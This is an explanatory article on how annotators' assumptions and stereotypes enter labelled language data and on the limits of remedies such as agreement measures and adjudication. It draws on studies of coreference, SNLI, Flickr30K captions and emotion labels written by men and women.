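# Annotator assumptions and stereotypes in labelled language data, and what reduces them

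## How a preconception becomes a label

Much language software depends on labelled data, which is text with answers attached. A person called an annotator reads each text and assigns a label, such as whether a hotel review is positive or negative, whether a forum post is abusive or acceptable, or which person a pronoun refers to. Developers train models on these labels and test the models by comparing their output with more labels of the same kind. Language models now assign labels too, so they also count as annotators.

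Label bias results when annotators' expectations push labels in the same wrong direction for a social group or a kind of text. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) illustrates this with pictures of engineers. Annotators who expect engineers to be men label too many of them male, and a model trained on those labels may then misclassify pictures of women engineers. The same can happen with text, which often leaves out details a picture would show, so annotators have more to fill in.

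### One sentence, six steps

In an invented example, a research team wants to know how people write about hospital staff. The team wants each sentence it collects labelled with the gender of every person mentioned and with its tone, which can be polite, neutral or rude. One sentence reads "The nurse told the doctor to wait outside."

The team first chooses texts, perhaps from news sites. In *Gender Bias in Transformer Models*, a survey of research on language models, Nemani, Joel and colleagues (2023) point out that well-known news outlets mostly reflect the perspective of white, middle-aged, educated, upper-middle-class people. They add that annotators can come to share the imbalances in the texts they label. An annotator who has read forty sentences in which the nurse is "she" may assume the nurse is a woman in a sentence with no pronoun.

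Next the team writes guidelines, the definitions, rules and examples that annotators have to apply. If the form offers only "woman" and "man", nobody can record that the sentence doesn't say. If it also offers "not stated" but the guidelines never mention job titles, each annotator has to decide whether "nurse" counts as evidence. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, use the term instruction bias for assumptions that enter through the wording or layout of a task. (Guidelines also differ in whether they ask annotators to apply one stated standard or to give their own view, which changes what can count as an error in the first place.)

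Five annotators then label the sentence. Four label the nurse as a woman and one chooses "not stated". The team wants a single label per sentence, so it aggregates the five by majority vote. The dataset therefore records "woman" and loses "not stated", the only label that matched the text.

Some teams also adjudicate cases where labels differ, either by asking an expert or by having the annotators discuss them. Here, adjudication could recover the right answer, but only because one annotator disagreed. If the fifth annotator had also written "woman", nobody would have reviewed the sentence. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a paper on educational data, that high agreement after discussion may reflect only the team's shared habits of judgement, unless the team documents how it resolved its differences.

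Finally, the team trains a model on most of the labelled sentences and tests it on the rest. The model learns to predict that nurses are women. The same five people labelled the test sentences, so these predictions count as correct.

### Three ways in

An annotator who assumes the nurse's gender is filling in missing information. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) measured how far annotators rely on gender to do this. They gave crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) Wikipedia passages, each with one pronoun and two names, and asked which name the pronoun referred to. They then hid clues to gender by replacing "he" and "she" with "they", "xey" or "ze", reducing first names to a random initial, changing surnames, swapping words like "sister" for "sibling", and removing "Mrs." and "Mr." Accuracy fell significantly when the gendered pronouns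 were replaced. Names also mattered, but once the pronouns were neutral, hiding all the other clues made essentially no further difference.

Cao and Daumé conclude that annotators rely most on gender-based inference, especially social stereotype, when they resolve pronouns. Their evidence is stronger for reliance on gender than for reliance on stereotype. Matching "she" to a woman's name is a sensible inference, and "xey" may confuse readers for reasons unrelated to stereotype. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of occupations, because words like "nurse" can appear anywhere in a text and the researchers could not remove them all.

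An assumption of this kind can be mostly true and still do damage. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) used US labour statistics to build a set of test sentences called WinoBias. In those statistics, women made up 90% of nurses. An annotator who always writes "woman" would be right about nine in ten of these nurses, but would mislabel every man, so the error rate would be zero for women and 100% for men. Such a difference between social groups, on comparable texts, is called a group gap, and the overall accuracy of 90% does not show it.

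A preconception can also change how an annotator judges words that are in the text. Suppose annotators are labelling tone, and half of them read that a nurse named Emily told the doctor to wait outside, while the other half read the same sentence about a nurse named James. If "rude" comes up more often for Emily, the name has changed the label. Dialect can work in a similar way. Cui and colleagues, drawing on 2019 work by Sap and colleagues, describe annotators who label friendly phrases in African-American Vernacular English as hateful because they don't know the dialect, which can happen without any ill will. In speech data, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which listeners' implicit bias was associated with differences in how clear they rated foreign-accented speakers.

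Other projects ask annotators to write. A team might show them the nurse sentence and ask for a second sentence that could also be true. "She was protecting her patient" comes easily, and it isn't a mistake, since the nurse could well be a woman. The problem shows only across thousands of answers, when nearly all the nurses are "she", so checking the answers one at a time would never reveal it. For WinoBias, annotators were encouraged to invent plausible encounters between people in different jobs, and each sentence was then duplicated with male and female pronouns. Duplication balances the pronouns, but it can't correct for what the writers found plausible.

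### Random error and label bias

A tired annotator who clicks the wrong box also produces a bad label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item and pushes the labels in no particular direction, from systematic error, which departs from the intended meaning in a consistent and predictable way. Label bias is systematic error tied to a social group or a kind of text. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a bias that most annotators share does not.

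Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to take labelling error apart:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to text $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. The difficulty of the text itself is $\beta_j$. The annotator's stable tendencies, such as a habit of favouring one answer, go into $\rho_i$, and passing distraction or fatigue into $\sigma_{ijt}$. (For categories such as "woman" and "man" the sum runs on an underlying scale, which a further function turns into a probability.)

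They fitted the model to 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled according to whether the second sentence followed from the first. Errors varied most between texts, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. Ambiguous texts had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous texts, so some of that link results from their method.

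Nobody knows $\mu_j$, so their main model uses the annotators' consensus instead and counts departures from it as errors. It therefore misses shared errors, which are mistakes that many annotators make on the same texts because they hold the same assumption. If all four annotators assume that the nurse is a woman, for example, the consensus is "woman" and the model records four correct labels. A second version of the model compares each annotator's labels with that annotator's own later review of them. This version also misses shared errors, because an annotator who still holds the assumption will approve the label again.

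### What kappa measures

Most projects judge their labels by how often annotators agree. The raw percentage is misleading because people who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

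| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. To find the agreement that chance would produce, multiply the rates at which the two use each label and add the results: 0.3 × 0.4 for statements plus 0.7 × 0.6 for requests gives 0.54. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached:

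$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea, and also works with any number of annotators and with missing labels.

Suppose annotators A and B label gender in 100 sentences that never state it, 50 about a nurse and 50 about an engineer. Both mark every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man. Observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 1. If the guidelines asked for what the text states, both annotators got all 100 labels wrong. A third annotator who marked every sentence "not stated" would have a kappa of 0 with either of them. A project that removes annotators who disagree with the rest would drop the only one who was right. Artstein and Poesio make the general point about witnesses, who may "share the same prejudice while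 still being objectively wrong".

Low kappa values also need careful interpretation. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of passages in news articles that could trigger readers' cognitive biases, two annotators agreed on 45 of 50 articles about whether one trigger, the bandwagon effect, was present. Kappa was only 0.23 because the trigger was so rare that chance alone would have given 87% agreement. For another trigger, negativity, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11. The first annotator had a lower threshold, but kappa alone doesn't distinguish this from scattered disagreement.

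Computational linguists have often treated a kappa of 0.8 as a guarantee that data are fit to use. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested that rule with a simulation. They generated 3,000 artificial items whose true labels they knew, then corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, producing 200 versions that ranged from chance to perfect agreement. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and scored it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and once against the true labels.

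When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network was largely unaffected and scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When they overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and below a certain level of agreement its score against the corrupted labels was too high. This could happen even with kappa above 0.8 if the items held only weak clues to the right label. The network is very simple by present standards, but the reasoning applies to any learner that looks for patterns, and a stereotype tied to a particular word is probably easier to learn than the simulated overuse.

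*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an automatic judge, a language model that scores texts, with two groups of human annotators who had rated the same items. Both groups were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge looked strongly validated when compared with one group, but its scores were uncorrelated with the other group's. At least one group must have been measuring something other than what the researchers wanted, and reliability figures could not be used to tell which.

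### Three yardsticks from outside

To detect a shared error, researchers need a comparison that doesn't come from the same annotators' agreement.

Matched texts are identical except for a cue to identity, such as a name (as with Emily and James), a pronoun or a dialect. The WinoBias sentences work this way, and so do the Winogender sentences from a separate 2018 paper, also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, though their makers built both sets to test software. If only the cue differs, any difference in labels must come from it, but in practice something else often differs too. Cao and Daumé call such editing "essentially impossible to do flawlessly", and Nemani and colleagues note that unrealistic swaps can mislead. Matched texts also can't show which of two differing labels is right, or reveal mistakes that annotators make equally on both versions.

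For feelings and intentions, researchers can ask the author. If someone reports having been angry when writing a message, researchers can compare this first-party label with readers' guesses. A mismatch may not reflect prejudice, because the text may omit things the author knew, and authors may misremember or distort what they felt. Errors in the same direction for one group of authors but not for another are stronger evidence of prejudice. Authors can report what they felt or intended, but their reports cannot establish whether a post is offensive to other people.

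Expert labels are the most familiar standard for checking annotations, but they can have the same faults they are meant to reveal. Thomas and colleagues warn that relying only on agreement among experts risks validating models that copy the experts' own biases and blind spots. The kind of expertise also matters. After their experiment with pronouns, Cao and Daumé suggested that gender-inclusive datasets may need "experiential experts", people who know the subject from their own lives, and a trained linguist may not be one.

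### The standard advice

In one passage of their survey, Nemani and colleagues say that annotators may have fixed ideas about the sentiment of a text or about the gender that goes with an occupation. These are almost exactly the two preconceptions in the hospital example. The survey recommends four remedies. Guidelines should address bias openly and require annotators to label the content, not their assumptions. Regular training and discussion should make annotators more aware of bias. Several annotators should label the same data, and a measure of their agreement should expose inconsistencies. Adjudication or a consensus procedure should settle the remaining disagreements.

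The advice is reasonable and common. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024) gives much the same list and adds annotators from varied backgrounds and an analysis of the finished labels. But neither work reports testing any of these measures. The passage in Nemani and colleagues cites a single study, from 2014, on machine-suggested labels for clinical trial announcements.

A test is useful because a remedy can succeed by one measure and fail by another. It might raise agreement between annotators, bring their labels closer to those of experts, or narrow the gap between social groups, but achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, if a guideline told annotators to mark every nurse as a woman unless the text said otherwise, they would agree almost perfectly but mislabel every male nurse whose sentence didn't mention his gender. Using several annotators and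 a round of adjudication would not change those labels.

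## Gender and occupation: what annotators write and what they infer

Annotators who write part of the data have more freedom than those who only assign labels, so their sentences are a good place to look for preconceptions about men, women and work. A much-studied example is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015 to train and test software for determining whether one sentence follows from another.

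### Sentences written from captions

SNLI contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences, and crowdworkers wrote the second sentence in each pair. Each worker received the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions for it: one that was definitely true (labelled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). Researchers call the original caption the premise and each new caption a hypothesis.

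Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, looked for stereotypes in the sentences the workers wrote. They counted which words turn up unusually often in a hypothesis when the premise contains a word such as "woman". Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

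$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_1, w_2) = \log \frac{P(w_1, w_2)}{P(w_1)\,P(w_2)}$$

Here $w_1$ is a word in the premise and $w_2$ a word in the hypothesis. In an invented example, a corpus yields a million such word pairs. "Woman" is the premise word in 50,000 of them, "hairdresser" is the hypothesis word in 40, and 16 pairs contain both. If the words were unrelated, "woman" would appear in about 5% of the 40 "hairdresser" pairs, or 2. The actual count is eight times as high, so PMI is $\log_2 8 = 3$. A PMI of 0 means no association, and a negative value means that the words occur together less often than expected by chance.

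PMI favours rare words. If "smiling" occurred in 20,000 pairs, 2,000 of them with "woman", its PMI would be only 1, even though 2,000 pairs matter more to the corpus than 16. A word that never appears without "woman" gets the highest possible score, however rare it is, which explains why the misspellings "wemon" and "gril" rank among the top words for "women" and "girl". To limit this problem, the researchers ignored combinations that occurred fewer than five times. They also tested whether each association could be due to chance, with a correction for the large number of comparisons. (The paper prints the test formula with sums where products belong, but Rudinger and May, in *snli ethics*, the published code, note that the results use the right version.)

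The top words for women included "hairdresser", "gossip", "husbands" and "bikinis", and those for men included "workers", "computers" and "engineers". The lists for children followed the same lines, with "ballerinas" and "dolls" for girls and "fighting" for boys. Not all of the words for jobs are equally good evidence:

| Premise word | Associated job words that passed the test | Associated job words that did not |
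|---|---|---|
| woman, women | hairdresser, actresses | receptionist |
| man, men | workers, engineers, cowboys | supervisors, contractors, lumberjacks, roofers |

"Actresses" and "cowboys" are gendered words, so it isn't surprising that they are associated with women and men respectively. Among the other words, "hairdresser", "workers" and "engineers" are the clearest signs of a link between gender and occupation. "Supervisors" and "contractors" also fit the stereotype, but their counts are too small to rule out chance.

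Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in the neutral pairs. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking workers for something that "might be true" encourages stereotypes because the caption constrains what they write less. One caption described an adult with red boots and a purse walking down the street, without giving a gender or an occupation. A worker wrote, in cruder words, that this was a prostitute looking for clients.

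SNLI's quality control checked how the two sentences in a pair relate and was not designed to catch stereotypes. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), several workers checked the label of each pair in the development and test sets, and the majority decided. The sentence about the prostitute is correct by that standard because the caption neither confirms it nor rules it out.

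### Other sources of the same words

Any association in SNLI could have entered with the original captions, which served as premises, or with the new captions that workers wrote as hypotheses. Rudinger and colleagues call the first caption bias and the second elicitation bias, and they paired premise words with hypothesis words to measure the second. The workers never saw the photographs, so the photographs could influence them only through the captions.

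Other words in a caption can also link "woman" to an occupation. Suppose that the captions describe women cutting hair more often than they describe men doing it. A worker who reads "A woman cuts a customer's hair" and writes "A hairdresser is working" has assumed nothing about gender, but every such pair strengthens the association between "woman" and "hairdresser". Word counts from a finished corpus can't separate this effect from workers' stereotypes, but an experiment with matched captions about women and men could.

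The task instructions also affect what annotators write. When workers needed a false caption for a picture of someone whose race or nationality the premise mentioned, many of them swapped in a different one, so the words most associated with one ethnic group are often the names of other groups. This reflects a quick way to finish the task, not a belief about anyone. Something similar may have affected gender, because a worker who wants a false sentence has a reason to write something unexpected. In the contradiction pairs, "gossip" is among the top ten words for men and "politics" is among the top ten for women, but neither passed the significance test, so this may be chance.

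*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) quotes Zhang and colleagues, who argued in 2017 that this way of collecting sentences was unlikely to produce a wide range of common-sense inferences. If the task narrows what people write, different writers should develop similar habits. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave nearly the same instructions to language models, using a third of the premises in SNLI's training set. They analysed the output of GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all 2023 models that newer ones have since replaced.

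The training sentences GPT-4 wrote contained the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually as a false caption. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could guess the label with 86–96% accuracy for the models' sentences, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. The gender stereotypes in the models' sentences resembled those in SNLI, with words for men linked to violence, work and physical activity. The models' sentences shared few words with the human ones, so the models weren't copying SNLI.

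This makes the instructions a more plausible cause, but it doesn't rule out the annotators' own stereotypes, because the models learned from human writing and could have picked up the same stereotypes there. The study also shows that word lists can be unstable. For SNLI itself, Proebsting and Poliak list "wrestling", "poker", "chess" and "cars" among the words for men, but none of these four was in the top five for "man" or "men" in 2017. The themes are similar, but a person has to identify them by reading the list, and Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiences, beliefs and biases influenced their reading.

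### Captions written from photographs

SNLI took its premises from Flickr30K, a collection of more than 30,000 photographs with five crowdsourced descriptions each. The researchers who collected the descriptions assumed that annotators who knew nothing about a photograph's background would describe only what it showed. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) gives evidence against this assumption.

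One photograph shows a young blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other. Only one of the five descriptions says just that. Two say that her boss is scolding or criticising her, one has a manager talking to an employee about job performance, and one has employees talking about work. Four annotators inferred a workplace from the pose, and two of them clearly identified the man as the boss.

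Van Miltenburg sorted such unwarranted inferences into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. Annotators described older people with children as parents, a man and a woman as lovers, college-aged people as students, and a man in a workshop as a graphic designer. Many of these guesses may be right, but the pictures don't establish them. Earlier researchers had complained that speculation made descriptions inconsistent. Van Miltenburg was more worried that stereotypes could make them consistent, because the five descriptions of an image would then share an error that no disagreement between them would reveal.

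He found his examples by browsing the photographs with a viewing tool he had built. This is a good way to discover what kinds of inference people make, but it doesn't show how often they make them or whether those rates differ between groups. To claim that annotators more readily describe men than women as the boss, a researcher would need to know how many comparable photographs show a man and how many show a woman in the same pose, and how often the descriptions call each of them the boss.

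Van Miltenburg did a count of this type for ethnicity. He checked 697 photographs whose descriptions mention a baby, and found 504 with white babies, 66 with Asian babies and 36 with black babies. A search for phrases such as "Asian baby" found ethnic labels for 5 of the white babies (about 1%), 3 of the Asian babies (about 5%) and 4 of the black babies (about 11%). The numbers are small and the search would have missed other wordings, but without the totals we could not tell whether annotators singled out some babies or merely saw more of them.

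The descriptions of the babies are an example of what psychologists call linguistic bias, a systematic difference in word choice that depends on the group of the person described. People tend to mention gender when it conflicts with their expectations, as in "female surgeon" or "male nurse". A single mention is weak evidence of bias, because an annotator who writes "a girls basketball game" may only be trying to be helpful.

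### Describing people at work

To control what annotators saw, Otterbacher (2018), in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, chose 12 stock photographs of smiling people in uniform. The photographs showed a black woman, a black man, a white woman and a white man in each of three jobs (bartender, firefighter and police officer). The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions by US crowdworkers who identified as white and as native speakers of English.

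The experiment tested a prediction from psychology that people use abstract terms to describe someone who fits their expectations and concrete terms to describe someone who doesn't. "He is professional and clean-cut" is abstract because it attributes lasting qualities to the man, while "He served a drink" is concrete. If annotators write "a brave firefighter" for men and "a firefighter holding a hose" for women, both captions can be accurate, but software trained on them will learn to connect bravery with men. Otterbacher measured abstraction by the share of strongly subjective words, and also had three analysts record whether each description mentioned character or mood, or passed judgement.

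Half of the task versions showed only the photograph. The other half added three tags, "smile", "strong" and "clever". Otterbacher chose these tags and used them for every picture, but presented them as "popular tags" from other users.

Without the tags, the gender of the person in the photograph made no significant difference to the share of subjective words for any job, although workers were more likely to pass judgement on the white woman bartender. With the tags, workers used more subjective words for men than for women among the bartenders and firefighters, but not among the police officers. The effects were modest, with gender accounting for about 6% of the variation for bartenders and 2% for firefighters.

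Otterbacher considers the fit with theory striking, but it is weaker for gender. The hypothesis excluded bartenders from the expected gender difference because women made up 56.1% of US bartenders in 2016. The theory did predict a difference for police officers, only 14.1% of whom were women, but none appeared. There were also only two women and two men per job, so features of individual photographs, such as a confident pose, could have affected the results. The study analysed the versions with and without tags separately, and a significant gap in only one of them doesn't establish that the tags widened the gap.

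Otterbacher had earlier analysed existing datasets and found the opposite, with more subjective language for women than for men. The pictures in those datasets were not limited to people in uniform, and Otterbacher couldn't control what they showed. The two results could both be right if different pictures prompt different stereotypes, but then a finding about one collection of photographs may not hold for another.

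### Deciding who "she" is

People tend to add details when they write or describe something. In coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person a word refers to, annotators only choose between names already in the text, but they still use gender to do so. Cao and Daumé found that neutral pronouns made workers less accurate.

The researchers ran two series of tests to find out which clues people use. In the first, they hid one kind of clue at a time in the original passages (pronouns, names, gendered nouns or titles) to measure how much each matters when the others are available. In the second, they hid all four, then restored them step by step, starting with the pronouns.

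A passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, illustrates the second series. With every clue hidden, she becomes "M. Booth", a sibling of "T. Schneider, 36th President of the United States", and "they" worked at the Library of Congress. A reader has to work out who "they" refers to from grammar and context. If only "she" is restored, the reader can reason that a US president is unlikely to be "she", and choose Booth. Cao and Daumé argue that any change at this step must come from social expectations about gender, because no other information about gender remains. But "they" can refer to Booth and Schneider together, so the change could also come from removing that ambiguity, which has nothing to do with stereotypes.

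The workers came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and earned a dollar for ten passages, which took seven minutes on average. The instructions prepared them for singular "they" and for newer pronouns such as "xey". The workers also rated their confidence, which correlated with their accuracy, so they had some sense of when they were guessing. Hiding gendered nouns or titles had no significant effect, but only 49% of the passages contained a gendered noun, and only 3% contained a title, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of titles.

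Cao and Daumé regard the measured effects as an upper bound, because hiding gender clues in finished text produces sentences that are harder to interpret than the ones people normally write. Writers rely on readers' assumptions. Someone who writes "John and Mary visited her mother" expects readers to connect "her" with Mary. If the names had been H. Martinez and R. Modi, the same writer would probably have written "Modi's mother".

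Cao and Daumé examined 13 English coreference datasets and found no guidelines or papers that told annotators what information to use when a reference was ambiguous. The guidelines for seven datasets contained 53 pronoun examples. Of these, 37 used "he", nine used "she", and none used "they" for a specific person.

The experiment shows that gender clues helped people find the right answer, but not that stereotypes led them to a wrong one. In the passage about the president's sister, the expectation that presidents are men gives the correct result. Testing for harm requires sentences in which the stereotype points to the wrong person, such as the Winogender sentences from 2018. In one of them, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", and other versions use "he" or "they". Only the paramedic could have known, whatever the pronoun. Cao and Daumé report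 that people resolved these sentences reliably, while the software of the time largely failed, typically by following the stereotype. People therefore seem able to disregard their expectations about an occupation when a sentence contains enough information. The danger is greater in a sentence such as "The nurse told the doctor to wait outside", where nothing contradicts an assumption about either person's gender.

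### Regularities and errors

*Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) distinguishes unwarranted inferences in captions from stereotypical mistakes, such as writing "man" for a woman because people associate the setting with men. Such a mistake is an error under any guidelines. An inference may turn out to be true, and whether it counts as an error depends on what the guidelines ask. If a text doesn't give a nurse's gender, "woman" is the wrong label when the guidelines ask what the text states, but the right one when they ask for the most likely gender.

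Van Miltenburg sees uses for both kinds of data. Software that interprets descriptions works better if it treats "baseball player" as probably referring to a man, but software that writes descriptions would spread the stereotype if it relied on the same association.

When texts don't give a gender, an annotator will be right most often by labelling every nurse a woman, though this mislabels all the men. Suppose women hold 70% of the positions in some occupation, and 100 texts each mention one person in that job without giving a gender. Labelling all 100 people as women yields 70 correct labels, while labelling a random 70 as women and the other 30 as men yields about 58. An annotator with accurate beliefs about an occupation can therefore produce labels that are more skewed than its actual gender split.

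Rudinger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Carpenter and colleagues in which crowdworkers exaggerated stereotypes when guessing the gender, age and education of people who wrote tweets. Detecting exaggeration requires a benchmark. In the labour statistics that Otterbacher used, women were 3.5% of US firefighters. Annotators who invented stories about firefighters would match the workforce if they wrote "she" 3.5% of the time, and would be exaggerating if they almost never did. The SNLI audit had no such figures for the jobs in its lists, so it couldn't distinguish exaggeration from a match with the workforce. For captions, the benchmark would have to be the people in the photographs, who may not resemble the workforce.

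A clear definition can make assumptions about occupations easier to recognise. In *Gender Bias in Text*, Doughman and Khreich (2022) had nine annotators with graduate-level training label 700 sentences that combined a job with a pronoun. "A programmer must always carry his laptop" counted as biased, because "his" applies to programmers in general, while "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop" did not. Agreement was fairly high (alpha = 0.75), but the annotators were judging pronouns that someone else had written, so the study didn't measure which gender they would have assumed themselves.

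Guesses based on names are especially unreliable for non-binary people. Cao and Daumé took non-binary people who have Wikipedia entries and looked up their names in a widely used list that assigns pronouns to names based on a large collection of text. Of the 41 people who used "they", the list assigned "he" to 39%, "she" to 32%, and "they" to only 5%.

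## Sentiment and emotion: annotators compared with the authors themselves

Researchers can often check an annotator's guess about an author's feelings against a first-party label from the author, who has information that no reader has. They may have no way to check a guess about a nurse's gender if the text doesn't give it.

### What authors report

Researchers collect these first-party labels in several ways, each with its own weakness. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019), in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, built the enISEAR dataset by asking crowdworkers in the UK and Ireland to describe an event that had made them feel a given emotion, completing a phrase such as "I felt joy when". Of the 1,001 events, 387 had happened years earlier, so some authors may have misremembered their feelings. The researchers also chose the emotion, so the label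 may leave out others the author felt. One person who was given shame wrote "when my daughter was rude to my wife", and may well have been angry too.

Users of TalkLife, a social media platform for sharing emotional experiences, tag each post with a mood. These tags depend little on memory, but they are meant to tell other people how the author feels, so some users may choose the mood they want to show.

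Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked US social media users to upload posts from the past year and mark every emotion they believed each post expressed, which isn't quite the same as what they felt at the time. One user introduced a pet dove, added a smiley, and chose love, excitement and optimism, though few readers would find optimism in that post. The researchers judged that 9.2% of the users' labels had no reasonable basis in the text, but kept them because they could still be true of the person who wrote the post.

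Unexpressed feelings and doubtful labels both raise the overall error rate. A difference in error rates between groups of authors is more informative, as long as these problems affect each group about equally.

### Descriptions by men and women

Men wrote 423 of the enISEAR descriptions and women wrote 578. For each one, five new annotators saw the text without the emotion word and chose which of seven emotions the author had most likely felt.

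Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, compared annotators' choices with the writers' original emotions. Annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. Using the majority label for each text lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%. This still left a gap of about five percentage points between men's and women's texts, because voting can't correct a mistake that most annotators make.

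The statistical evidence for this gap is moderate. For the 5,005 individual labels, the p-value is 0.001, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the author's gender made no difference. But that calculation treats the five labels for each text as independent, even though a confusing description tends to mislead several annotators at once. Using the majority label for each text avoids this problem and gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0 to 10 percentage points.

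Some emotions are much harder to recognise than others, so the gap could have arisen because men described more of the hard ones. Troiano and colleagues published the counts needed to check this.

| Emotion | Texts by men | Texts by women | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 60 | 83 | 1% |
| Sadness | 62 | 81 | 14% |
| Fear | 66 | 77 | 17% |
| Anger | 62 | 81 | 26% |
| Guilt | 59 | 84 | 27% |
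| Disgust | 57 | 86 | 40% |
| Shame | 57 | 86 | 53% |

Based on these figures, if annotators read men's and women's texts equally well within each emotion, their error rates would be 24.9% on men's texts and 25.7% on women's. Women wrote a slightly larger share of the difficult descriptions, so the mix of emotions can't explain why annotators made more mistakes with men's.

### Stereotypes or writing style

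Annotators can apply a stereotype about men only to a text they think a man wrote. The enISEAR annotators were not told the authors' gender, but some texts contain hints. Many readers would assume that the person who mentioned "my wife" was a man. A larger gap in texts like this one would suggest stereotyping, but Smirnov and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

When a text contains no hints, the gap must come from something else, such as the events people chose or the words they used. Smirnov and colleagues cite research showing that women express emotions more openly, especially positive ones, and that men find it harder to describe their feelings.

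Troiano and colleagues also built a German version of the dataset, in which men wrote 78% of the descriptions. The German descriptions were about half as long as the English ones, yet annotators chose the wrong emotion slightly less often (24% of the time, compared with 25%). So emotions are not necessarily hard to identify in short descriptions, and they may not always be harder to identify in men's. The two versions differ in language, authors and annotators, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

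Annotators may also find familiar kinds of writing easiest to read. This could produce a gap even if they had no particular beliefs about men or women. Troiano and colleagues asked only the authors for their gender, so they couldn't test whether women annotators did better with women's texts.

A direct test for stereotypes would give annotators the same description, attributed to a man for some and to a woman for others. The enISEAR dataset has no matched texts of this kind. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) applied a similar idea to software. They wrote 8,640 English sentences designed to reveal differences in treatment by race and gender, and ran them through 219 sentiment analysis systems. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher scores for one race or gender.

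### Classifiers and 1.7 million posts

Smirnov and colleagues mainly studied automatic classifiers. They compared the classifiers' output with 16 of the mood tags, such as Lonely and Excited, on 1,711,514 TalkLife posts by 146,883 people who gave their gender as male or female.

They preregistered their method and two opposing hypotheses. The first was that classifiers would make more errors with women's posts, partly because annotators may hold stereotypes about how men and women use language. For this they cite the survey by Nemani and colleagues, which also recommends the standard remedies. The second was that classifiers would make more errors with men's posts, because men express emotion less openly.

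The researchers counted a valence error when a classifier labelled a negative post as positive or the reverse, and a salience error when it labelled an emotional post as neutral. Nine classifiers of established types made significantly more valence errors with men's posts in most of the comparisons:

- all 18 comparisons by overall sentiment
- 43 of 45 by emotion
- 115 of 144 by mood tag

They never made significantly more errors with women's posts. Nine language models showed the same tendency in an exploratory analysis. These were small models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, that the researchers could run privately, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

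Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the classifiers had learned the gap from human annotators, so they turned to enISEAR. But three of the nine established classifiers don't learn from labelled posts. They match the words in a post against a dictionary of the feelings each word conveys, and the compilers of those dictionaries weren't judging any particular author. These tools also did worse with men's posts, so men probably use fewer of the listed words or use them differently. The compilers may have favoured words that women use more, but that bias wouldn't involve an assumption about who wrote a post.

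Whatever its cause, the gap can distort research. Suppose that loneliness is equally common in a group of women and a group of men, and that a classifier misses a fraction $e$ of the women's lonely posts and $e + \Delta$ of the men's. The women will then seem lonelier than the men by a proportion

$$\hat{k} = \frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)} - 1$$

With invented error rates of 30% for women and 37% for men, this is 0.70/0.63 − 1, or about 11%. In the actual results, $\hat{k}$ was above 10% for 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and as high as 50% for some.

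The results only partly fit a stereotype of angry men and sad women, which would predict a small gap for anger and a larger one for sadness. The average $\hat{k}$ was 4–5% for Annoyed, Frustrated and Angry and 9% for Sad, but it was 17% for Furious, the second-highest figure after Excited (24%). The classifiers had no information about gender beyond the posts, whereas other research has tested how language models attribute emotions when given a person's gender.

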